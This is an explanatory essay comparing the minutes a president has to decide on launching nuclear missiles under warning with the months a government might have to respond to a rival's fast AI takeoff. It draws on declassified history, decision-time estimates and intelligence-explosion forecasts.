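# Launch on warning and missile flight times as an analogy for compressed AI decision windows

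## What launch on warning is and why it is compared with AI

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before the attacking warheads land. It applies to a country that keeps some of its long-range missiles in underground silos, which an enemy can find and target because they don't move. The country also has radars and satellites that can detect enemy missiles in flight. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, and for part of that time the country under attack can still launch its own missiles. If its leader waits for the warheads to land, there may be few silo missiles left to fire.

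Some writers on artificial intelligence expect similar time pressure. They suppose that one state's AI could improve so quickly that its rivals would have only months to respond before that state gained an irreversible advantage. These writers take much of their vocabulary from nuclear deterrence (dissuading an adversary by making it expect to lose more than it gains). But launch on warning is a narrower subject, and whether it resembles an AI race depends on the details of how it works.

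### Missiles that cannot move

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study requested by the US Congress, sets out when a president would face this choice. There must be a warning that part of the nuclear force is in danger, the threatened weapons must be unable to escape, and there must be enough time to order and carry out a strike with them. Submarines on patrol rarely meet these conditions because they are hard to find and can take evasive action. Bombers can move to another base if the warning comes early enough, but intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos cannot move out of danger.

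The idea of launch on warning dates to the late 1950s, according to records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group in Washington. In June 1959, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, pointed out that sensors able to detect Soviet missiles during launch would give the United States time to fire its own missiles before it lost them. Within about a year, the planning board of the National Security Council objected that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be called back. It doubted that US doctrine would ever permit a launch of "irrecallable" weapons based only on a warning system. According to a witness, Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary, even if it had to buy 10,000 missiles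 so that enough would survive an attack.

New technology, however, made launch on warning more practical. Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM that the Air Force began to deploy in 1962, could leave its silo within seconds of an order, whereas earlier liquid-fuelled missiles took up to fifteen minutes. Warning satellites followed in the early 1970s. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer at that time and later a persistent critic of the posture, recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) published the first official confirmation that a dedicated launch-on-warning option entered the US nuclear war plan on 1 October 1979. That same autumn William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House national security staff, advised cancelling the option, but the administration kept it. Odom argued that the warning systems were not good enough to establish that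 the missiles were under attack, and that the American missiles would in any case land on empty Soviet silos.

Launch on warning was officially called "launch under attack", which has caused some confusion because people used the term in two ways. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, defined it as carrying out the war plan after tactical warning of a nuclear attack and before the first impact, which is the same as launch on warning. Other officials and analysts used the term only for a launch that waits until instruments have confirmed a nuclear explosion, which is more cautious but leaves even less time.

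Many of the option's supporters valued it for its effect on Soviet planners and had little wish to use it. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, argued in a January 1971 memorandum that Moscow would see nothing to gain from a first strike if it knew that the Minuteman missiles could be launched in time, though he added that he was not recommending the policy. Burr's documents also record Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, remarking in 1975 that it did the United States no harm to look irrational to the Soviets on this point. A Reagan directive later made the ambiguity official by stating that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but would leave Soviet planners in strong doubt about what it might do. Chambers and colleagues found much the same policy in 2019, when the United States still had the option but said that it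 did not depend on it. Russian policy is harder to document, but the National Security Archive reads Vladimir Putin's public remarks in October 2018 as strongly suggesting that Russia plans to launch on warning.

### Riding out an attack, and striking first

The alternative is ride-out, which means absorbing an attack before retaliating with the forces that survive. For example, a president might keep the missiles in their silos, wait for reports of the damage and then order submarines to fire.

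Ride-out is a serious choice only for a country with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after suffering a nuclear attack. Britain, for example, keeps its nuclear missiles on submarines, so an enemy that destroyed every military base in the country could still expect retaliation from sea. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global risks, that this capability is the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. If both sides have it, a first strike is suicidal, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. A second-strike capability also removes most of the urgency from a warning, since a leader who is sure of being able to retaliate later has much less reason to launch immediately. McNamara's 10,000 missiles would have provided the same assurance by sheer numbers.

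In public debate, people often confuse two ways of striking first. A pre-emptive attack is made in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent or under way, as when Israel attacked Egypt in 1967. A preventive attack is made when no enemy attack is imminent, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981.

Burr places launch on warning just short of pre-emption. The two rely on different evidence. Early US plans for pre-emption assumed "strategic warning", intelligence that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack, for example by dispersing its forces. Launch on warning needs "tactical warning", a report that the missiles are already in the air. A leader who acts on tactical warning does not have to guess at the enemy's intentions, because if the sensors are right, the enemy has already attacked. This is one of the harder features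 to reproduce in the AI case.

### Takeoff, explosion, advantage

In AI forecasting, "takeoff" is the transition from AI that roughly matches human ability to AI that far exceeds it. A takeoff is fast if it happens within months or a few years. For example, a system might do the work of a competent engineer in January and outperform every scientist and military planner by December. Some people mean an even shorter period. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, spoke of weeks or months.

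The usual reason for expecting such speed is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Human researchers now set much of the pace. If AI systems could do all of the research, a developer could use large numbers of them to design their successors, which would do the next round faster. If two countries are three months apart and progress at the same steady rate, the gap stays at three months. But if the leader automates its research and the work goes ten times as fast, it will do the equivalent of thirty months of research at the old pace in the three months before the follower automates its own.

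That sum assumes that extra research keeps producing gains. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from an AI policy think tank, suggests it might, because chip production and algorithms both have many orders of magnitude left to improve. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field.) The size of the starting gap is also in dispute. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the idea that one state could pull decisively ahead, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that months could be enough, because whichever country first achieves fully autonomous AI research might leap ahead shortly afterwards. If that is right, a close race gives no protection and may just mean that neither side knows who will get there first.

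The leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could stop it from getting its way. Including nuclear-armed rivals makes this a very demanding standard. IAPS describes a slightly weaker position, dominance in which competitors are greatly outmatched militarily, but a greatly outmatched country may still be able to destroy its enemy's cities. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who was interviewed alongside Lalwani, gave the example of North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic strength and still cannot make it do much that it does not want to do. He thought the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" conflated several different things.

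To fully overcome a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would probably have to defeat the rival's second-strike capability. Lalwani described three ways to attempt this: destroying the whole arsenal at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever was left. Winter-Levy allowed that AI might also create forms of power that bypass nuclear weapons, but he expected the threat of retaliation to keep constraining states as long as it remained credible.

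### The comparison, and who makes it

In its strongest form, the comparison is that in both cases a leader must act on uncertain evidence before a deadline set by someone else's technology. The deadline is the arrival of the warheads in launch on warning, and the moment when a rival's AI puts that rival out of reach in a fast takeoff. Waiting would improve the evidence but use up the time left to act on it. Mistakes in either direction could be catastrophic. A president who launches on a false alarm starts a nuclear war, and a government that attacks a rival's data centres over a misjudged threat may start one too. A leader who holds back from a real threat may lose the means of resisting it.

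Both situations have a short decision window, meaning the time left to choose a response after subtracting the time needed to detect the event, assess it and carry out the response. This window can be much shorter than the event itself. If an AI takeoff lasted six months, and a government needed two months to notice it, two to agree on what it meant and one to carry out a response, its leaders would have one month to decide.

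A rival's AI project is not an attack in flight, so a state that sabotaged it would be acting preventively. Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor seems a closer precedent than launch on warning. A defender of the comparison can answer that the closing window matters more than the category of attack. Chambers and colleagues define a constrained time window broadly, as a perceived opportunity to use nuclear weapons to achieve some objective before the situation worsens or the option disappears, and they apply the term to hours or days as well as minutes. An AI race is broadly similar, though on a scale of months. This answer has some force, but it leaves out the fact that makes launch on warning even arguably defensible, which is that the enemy has already fired.

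Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials often compare superintelligence to nuclear weapons, and asks how useful the comparisons are. Most draw on the nuclear age in general, such as the Manhattan Project, the few years when only the United States had the bomb, and the theory of deterrence. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, is modelled on mutual assured destruction. That doctrine rests on each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which makes launching on warning unnecessary. MAIM's threat, however, is useful only before the rival succeeds, so its timing is closer to launch on warning than to mutual assured destruction.

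*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the US policy research organisation RAND, borrows game theory from the strategists of the early nuclear period. It applies the theory to a race between the United States and China towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual work. Its simplest model is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In this version, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Later versions of the model allow pre-emptive strikes.

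*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. "Rideout" echoes the nuclear term for absorbing an attack before responding. The strategy would make the United States resilient enough to come through the transition to AGI however the race turned out. It therefore differs from any plan to act before a deadline in the same way that riding out an attack differs from launching on warning.

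Analysts of fast takeoff come closest to addressing the problem of short decision times. Rodriguez, summarising her interview with Winter-Levy, wrote that a very fast takeoff could shrink the time adversaries have to adapt. Winter-Levy had compared how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states can adjust. When progress is faster, "windows of vulnerability" open. Slow bureaucracies could open them even if AI itself advanced at a moderate pace. He was concerned with the survival of nuclear forces over months and years. Applying his argument to the few minutes a president has to decide on a launch is a further step that needs testing in several respects.

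One question is how long leaders would have to decide. Physics largely fixes a missile's flight time, but nobody knows how long an AI takeoff would last, and a rival might not notice the start. Another is what a leader loses by waiting. A missile left in its silo may be destroyed within half an hour, while a state that falls behind in AI might keep its submarines and its power to retaliate. A third is how good the warning would be. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay critical of MAIM, argues that there is no obvious threshold of AI progress at which to attack, and Winter-Levy noted that a breakthrough in using AI to process intelligence might be almost invisible from outside. How people decide under such pressure is a separate question, because Chambers and colleagues list groupthink, cognitive bias and information overload as sources of miscalculation in their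 own right, and more time would not necessarily fix them. The last question is what governments could do beforehand, in either case, to lengthen the window.

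## How a half-hour missile flight leaves minutes to decide

Of the half hour that a missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States, the president gets only a few minutes. A subtraction gives the decision window:

*decision window = flight time − detection − assessment − briefing − transmission and launch*

Detection runs from the enemy's launch until an alert reaches a command centre. During assessment, staff check the alert and try to get the president and advisers on the line. In the briefing, an officer explains the president's options. Transmission and launch last from the president's choice until the missiles leave. The steps overlap a little, since staff can start preparing an order while the president is still talking, but this saves little time.

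### From the rocket plume to the empty silo

The first evidence of an attack is the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Infrared satellites detect it and send the data to ground stations, which pass it on to decision-makers, as The National Interest's *How to Buy Decision-Making Time During a Nuclear Attack* describes. China's satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025). American satellites are presumably no slower.

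Radar then provides an independent check. The US military requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an incoming missile before it retaliates. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) calls this rule "dual phenomenology". A fault that causes a false alarm on an infrared satellite is unlikely to cause one on a radar at the same moment. But a ground radar generally cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above the horizon, so the check takes time. The first American warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, so a missile was already about halfway through its flight when they detected it.

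Meanwhile, officers set up an emergency conference call. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the call should include the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Blair reported in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korean and other missiles, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president with only the head of Strategic Command, the military command responsible for US nuclear forces.

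The advisers can only advise, because the president has sole authority over nuclear use. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this authority to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options, which the president can also find on a single page in the "football", the briefcase that a military aide keeps nearby. Blair wrote that this briefing may last only 30 seconds in some high-threat situations.

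Once the president has chosen, the Pentagon's war room takes a few seconds to check a code from a card that the president carries. Writing and sending the order takes a couple of minutes more. The order is shorter than a tweet and contains the war plan, the time to begin, a code to unlock the weapons, and a code that the launch crews compare with one in their safe. The crews then need little more than a minute to carry it out. Blair estimated that up to 400 Minuteman missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president gave the order.

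Nobody can call back a missile after launch. A bomber has a crew that can turn around, and Burr describes a system, approved by Eisenhower in 1958, in which bombers would fly to holding points near Soviet territory and wait for orders to attack or go home. A missile has no crew aboard, and an enemy might try to seize any radio link that could destroy it in flight. A launch can therefore be stopped only before the launch crews act, and the chance of that is small because the order goes straight from the Pentagon to the crews, and senior commanders receive it at the same moment. Blair thought that a cancellation from Strategic Command would almost certainly arrive too late.

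### Working through the subtraction

Start with a thirty-minute flight. Allow three and a half minutes for detection (the middle of the Pentagon's range for China), half a minute for the briefing and five minutes for transmission and launch. That leaves 21 minutes, which the officers assessing the warning must share with the president. If they wait for radar confirmation fifteen minutes into the flight, assessment takes up eleven and a half of the 21:

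*30 − 3.5 − 11.5 − 0.5 − 5 = 9.5 minutes*

A missile fired from a submarine near the coast may take only fifteen minutes. The other steps don't shrink to match. With the same allowances for detection, briefing and launch, six minutes remain for assessment and decision together. If checking the warning took four of them, the president would have two:

*15 − 3.5 − 4 − 0.5 − 5 = 2 minutes*

An enemy could also aim its first missiles at the people and equipment needed to give the order. Chambers and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), considered an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. A mid-1981 Pentagon report in the National Security Archive's collection allowed three and a half minutes between the first Soviet missile breaking the surface of the sea and the first strikes on American command and communications. No combination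 of systems and procedures could complete the assessment, decision and order that quickly.

In such a case the decision window is negative, and the president cannot launch on warning. A government can then ride out the attack or give someone else the authority to respond. Blair noted that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan extensively delegated nuclear authority to military commanders, and that the United States cut this back at the end of the Cold War because it weakened civilian control.

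### Why the published estimates disagree

Brown, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, first subtracted only the launch time from the half-hour flight. He allowed two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for American submarines, which left between 18 and 28 minutes for everything else. He then quoted a 2012 estimate by Global Zero, a disarmament group that Blair helped to found, that the president would have at most twelve minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service estimates less than ten. Lewis estimates two to three minutes at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

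These estimates all assume a flight of about half an hour, so most of the disagreement must come from the time allowed for checking the warning. The table shows how each estimate would divide the 21 minutes in the example above.

| Estimate | President's time to decide | Time left for assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Global Zero, quoted by Brown | at most 12 minutes | at least 9 minutes |
| Congressional Research Service | less than 10 minutes | more than 11 minutes |
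| Blair | 6 minutes or less | at least 15 minutes |
| Lewis | 2 to 3 minutes at best | 18 to 19 minutes |

Analysts get an estimate of the president's decision time near the top of the range if they expect officers to report to the president as soon as satellites raise the alarm, and near the bottom if they expect officers to rule out a false alarm first. A short window therefore partly reflects caution, because officers have used the extra minutes to make sure the attack is real.

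The estimates also measure slightly different things. The Congressional Research Service counts the time needed to absorb the information and review the options, whereas Blair's six minutes begin after the briefing. A few months before he published the six-minute figure, the Japan Times (2017) reported his estimate as at most ten minutes. Both numbers were upper limits, and a president whose advisers were slow to join the call could have less time.

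Launch time matters too, and older estimates varied widely. An early study by the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, also in the National Security Archive's collection, found that launch crews needed eleven minutes to receive, check and carry out an order. Air Force doctrine had set that interval so that no crew would try to launch before all the others were ready. Decoding and transmitting messages took another four minutes. Blair, a former launch officer, thought that this was out of date and that the crews needed three minutes at most. Using the study's total of fifteen minutes instead of five in the first calculation would turn a window of nine and a half minutes into a shortfall of thirty seconds. A 1975 RAND report estimated that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, two minutes more than Blair allowed for them to leave their silos.

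No president has gone through the whole sequence in earnest, so nobody can say which figure is right. The lowest is sensible to plan around if the concern is a mistaken launch, because it gives the most weight to checking for false alarms. But the deadline applies only to a president who wants to fire the silo missiles before the attack lands. Defenders of the option, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarises, reply that a president can always wait, and that advisers today would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. According to a less reassuring assessment published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), a president under such time pressure might respond to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack.

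### How the option entered the war plans

When the United States began building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a radar network, officials had to ask what they could do with fifteen minutes' warning. The National Security Council's planning board thought that was hardly enough time to assess an attack, decide on a response and send the order. Robert McNamara was more confident, despite his reported vow never to launch on warning. In November 1961 he told Senator John Stennis that fifteen minutes was enough to consult the president and launch all the bombers on alert and some of the Atlas missiles. Burr doubts this, because the liquid-fuelled Atlas could not launch quickly unless its crew had already fuelled it.

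The Minuteman solved that problem. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the secretary of the Air Force told President Kennedy that the first twenty could all be launched in thirty seconds once they were on normal alert. From then on, launch speed mattered less than the speed of the warning and of the people who had to act on it.

By 1968 Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and the silo missiles, had a new reason to want a quick launch. Its planners were studying a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles from launching while slower Soviet ICBMs were on their way. A SAC history in the National Security Archive's collection concluded that firing on warning was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable", probably because it would have reduced the president's control. The planners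 hoped that better sensors and faster top-level procedures would change this. The following year the White House was still preparing to dismiss the idea as dangerous and irresponsible, partly because half the initial reports from one type of radar were false.

Satellites weakened the technical objections during the 1970s, but many insiders still disliked the policy. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran of several administrations, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis but conceded that the Minuteman's vulnerability might force the country into it. In its 1975 report, RAND recommended building the capability as a deterrent and keeping quiet about it. A 1978 Pentagon study for the Carter administration found that the capability already existed. The study accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy,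 have to do so".

The Carter administration still added the option to its war plan the next year. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, had argued since 1970 that the possibility of such a launch would make an attack on the Minuteman fields risky and unattractive. A targeting review he approved said that launch under attack could strengthen deterrence as an interim measure but could not replace efforts to make the missiles less vulnerable. It also recommended a broad set of Soviet targets, but the war planners chose the narrower set that William Odom criticised.

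Odom also objected that if the president fired the Minuteman missiles and then ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the first explosions would destroy many of the American warheads arriving after them, an effect planners call "fratricide". He urged his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to ask Brown to withdraw the option. Brzezinski probably never passed the memorandum on. A 1980 presidential directive on nuclear targeting kept the same compromise, stating that launch on warning was not US policy but requiring planned options for it.

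Under Reagan in the 1980s, planners expanded the launch-on-warning option from a strike by Minuteman missiles alone to one that included bombers and submarine-launched missiles. The administration also spent heavily on command and communications, partly because of the 1981 finding that the existing systems were too slow. Reagan's directive left Soviet planners uncertain about the missiles but clearly required bombers to be ready to take off on warning.

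Official policy still left the president free to wait, but General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said the military had never accepted riding out an attack at the operational level. He said it had built a system that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Blair, who quotes Butler, called this "jamming" the president and reported in 2018 that nuclear exercises still included it.

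George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised hair-trigger alert while campaigning but kept the missiles on alert once in office. According to Brown, Obama directed the Pentagon in his 2013 guidance to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it.

### American, Russian and Chinese policy now

The United States still has the option of prompt launch, although it may matter less than it did. The Congressional Research Service judged in 2024 that it might no longer dominate US war plans, which also include smaller and delayed responses. A Pentagon review under way in 2026 seems to be moving further in that direction. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes plans to put more emphasis on limited nuclear strikes in regional wars and less on "damage limitation" (destroying or disabling an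 enemy's nuclear forces before they can do harm). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, considers a regional nuclear war a greater danger than a surprise mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026).

This could weaken one of the original reasons for a fast launch. Cold War planners wanted to hit Soviet missile sites and bomber bases before the missiles and bombers had left. The other reason, saving the Minuteman force, would remain as long as the Minuteman missiles sat in silos.

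Russia's position is harder to establish. Soviet planners considered pre-emption, launch on warning and retaliation after an attack, but at first their warning systems were too poor for a quick launch, even once their missiles were capable of one. In the late 1970s US intelligence reported that as much as 70 per cent of the Soviet ICBM force could be ready to launch in about three minutes. Blair believed that launch on warning later became central to Soviet and then Russian planning, while Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet Union never had such a posture.

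In case its leaders did not have time to decide, the Soviet Union also deployed Perimeter in 1985, a semi-automatic system of command missiles in heavily protected silos. As Brown explains, these missiles would fly above the destruction and broadcast the launch order to the surviving ICBMs. Such a system makes it more credible that a country could wait out an attack before retaliating, which reduces the need to launch on warning. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which the Kremlin revised in November 2024, nonetheless lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use, which allows a launch on warning but does not require one.

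China's policy is changing fastest. It considered launch on warning in the 1970s and 1980s, when its early-warning systems proved unreliable, according to Erickson (2021). The Department of Defense now believes China is probably making progress towards an "early warning counterstrike", its own version of launch on warning. China has added warning satellites and large radars that can corroborate their alerts. It has also probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with solid-fuelled missiles, and in December 2024 its forces practised launching several ICBMs in quick succession. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and a counterstrike on warning would be consistent with that promise only if the warning was correct.

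It is unclear whether China has a safeguard like the American two-sensor rule. It has the satellites and radars to apply one, but Richter and Tom doubt that doing so is a priority. They found that Chinese military researchers often try to combine data from many sensors into a single verdict, sometimes using AI. This can be faster and reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor. But an officer who receives only the combined result may not be able to tell whether the satellite and the radar each detected the missile separately. Their evidence comes mostly from technical papers and public writings, so Richter and Tom do not claim to know China's actual launch rules.

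Newer weapons make confirmation harder for everyone. A cruise missile may fly for hours, but it gives off far less heat than a ballistic missile and stays close to the ground, so a defender may not detect it until it has nearly arrived. Stealth bombers are similarly hard to detect early. Many of these weapons can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and Richter and Tom cite a Chinese expert who warned that nobody could tell which kind was on an approaching Tomahawk cruise missile.

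Hypersonic glide vehicles launch on rockets, so satellites can still detect the launch. They then glide at a lower altitude than a ballistic warhead, so ground radars detect them later, and they can change course, which makes their targets harder for officers to predict. The flight may last about as long as a ballistic missile's, but assessment may take up more of it. The Washington Times (2026) reported a US intelligence estimate that China had 600 hypersonic missiles and would have 4,000 hypersonic weapons by 2035.

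Even ordinary missiles have become harder to assess because there are more launches to track. According to Blair, no false alarm reached the president during the Cold War, but in the decade or so before 2018 presidents received several reports of ambiguous threats in progress. Officers had begun to call earlier, before they knew what they had detected, to give the president more time.

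## How much time a fast AI takeoff would leave a rival

The subtraction that gives a president's decision window also works for a government watching another country's AI project, although the terms run to months or years and nobody knows their true values. Call the country with the most advanced AI the leader and its rival the follower. The follower's decision window, or slack, is:

*slack = (growth + conversion) − (noticing + judging + acting)*

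Growth lasts from the moment AI can do AI research without people until it far exceeds human ability. Conversion lasts from then until the leader can use that AI against the follower, for example through a weapon, a missile defence or control of the follower's computer networks. The second bracket is the time the follower's government needs to respond. In the formula, conversion starts when growth ends, but the leader could use partly improved AI to start work on weapons earlier. In that case the two periods would overlap and the total would be shorter.

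This section assumes that the government needs five months, as in the earlier example: two to notice, two to judge and one to act. The figure stays the same however fast the AI improves, because AI that speeds up research would not necessarily speed up cabinets and legislatures. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to technology advancing at its usual pace while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They note that American regulators met to consider emergency use of Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because such meetings require fifteen days' public notice. If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's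 ultimatum.

### How fast AI could improve

Most estimates of growth time depend on two opposing effects. One is the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion, in which more efficient software lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. The other is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The balance between them is called the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last.

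The broadest recent assessment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. It cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, which Ho and Whitfill derived from historical data on three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

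In the simplest version of the model, progress accelerates much faster with an *r* of 1.9 than with an *r* of 1.2. At 1.9, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 28 per cent less time than the one before, so progress becomes ten times faster after seven doublings, when the software is 128 times as efficient. At 1.2, each doubling takes only about 11 per cent less time, and the same acceleration requires twenty doublings, or a millionfold gain in efficiency. The software might reach its limits before then. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation as people to learn, a gap of about seventeen doublings, although they think the best possible software would be far more efficient than a human brain.

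Their own forecast starts from current trends. Each year, developers increase the computing power used in the largest training runs about 4.5-fold, and better algorithms make each unit of it about three times as effective. Together these raise "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. Developers can use these gains to make models cheaper to run, and they also increase the hardware for running models about 2.5-fold each year. The number of AI workers they could run at a given level of ability therefore grows about 25-fold a year, while the human research workforce grows by about 4 per cent.

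MacAskill and Moorhouse also draw on modelling by Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. From this they estimate a roughly even chance of a software feedback loop that would accelerate AI progress. They guess that AI research effort would grow on average at least 50-fold a year over a decade with the loop, and at least 12-fold a year without it. They conclude that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They calculate that this would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade. Their conservative scenario, which starts when AI matches human researchers, has a ten-millionfold increase.

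The margin looks enormous, but it depends on how useful the extra researchers are. One of the paper's footnotes covers a case where many AI researchers would have to wait for the same experiments, so each doubling of their number adds only a fixed amount to the rate of progress. Ten million times as much research effort would then raise productivity growth from 1.5 per cent a year to about 20 per cent. That is only a little above the tenfold target, and it makes no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

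The time needed to produce each new AI system also matters. Ord (2026) calls this the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI systems might take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI systems would then run twice as fast and finish the second doubling in one year, the third in half a year, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time computing speed would be infinite.

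Nobody expects infinite speed, but the example helps show what a runaway would require. Ord proves that capability can grow without limit before a fixed date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to infinity. If every generation took at least a month, at most 48 would fit into Solomonoff's four years, and capability would stay finite however large each improvement was, though it could still grow faster than exponentially.

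Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. Developers can revise the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it capable. A better method for the main training run takes months, and a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can last three months or more. A six-month takeoff has room for only two of those, so most of the improvement would have to come from shorter runs or upgrades to existing models.

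In the trajectory Ord finds most plausible, AI improves exponentially while people do the research, accelerates as it replaces them, then improves exponentially again at machine speed until it approaches a ceiling. A follower would still have reason to worry, because even a tenfold speed-up with no runaway would deliver a decade of progress each year. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that self-improving AI would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, but he thought one was a credible possibility.

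The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* among what may be the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) groups him with critics who say that arguments for an intelligence explosion rest on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth or about what greater intelligence would achieve.

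The estimates of *r* are a partial answer to him, since they are based on data. But the data are few, and they come from a period when people did the research. Even if *r* is above 1 over a short period, it may not stay there. Ord adds that the shape of a growth curve can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

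Limited computing power could also slow a takeoff, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, but nobody knows how far they can extend this method.

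Experts have been similarly divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked researchers how likely explosive technological progress would be after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was a 20 per cent chance within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. Most respondents therefore expected a gap long enough to give a rival years to respond, but a one-in-five chance is far too high for a defence ministry to ignore.

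### Whether the speed-up has begun

AI companies now have some direct evidence about the feedback loop, but it is mixed. Chan and colleagues write that, according to Anthropic, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. They judged in September that the productivity gains were still too small to start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

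In October, Google DeepMind's safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant speed-up in the lab's own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The lab's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

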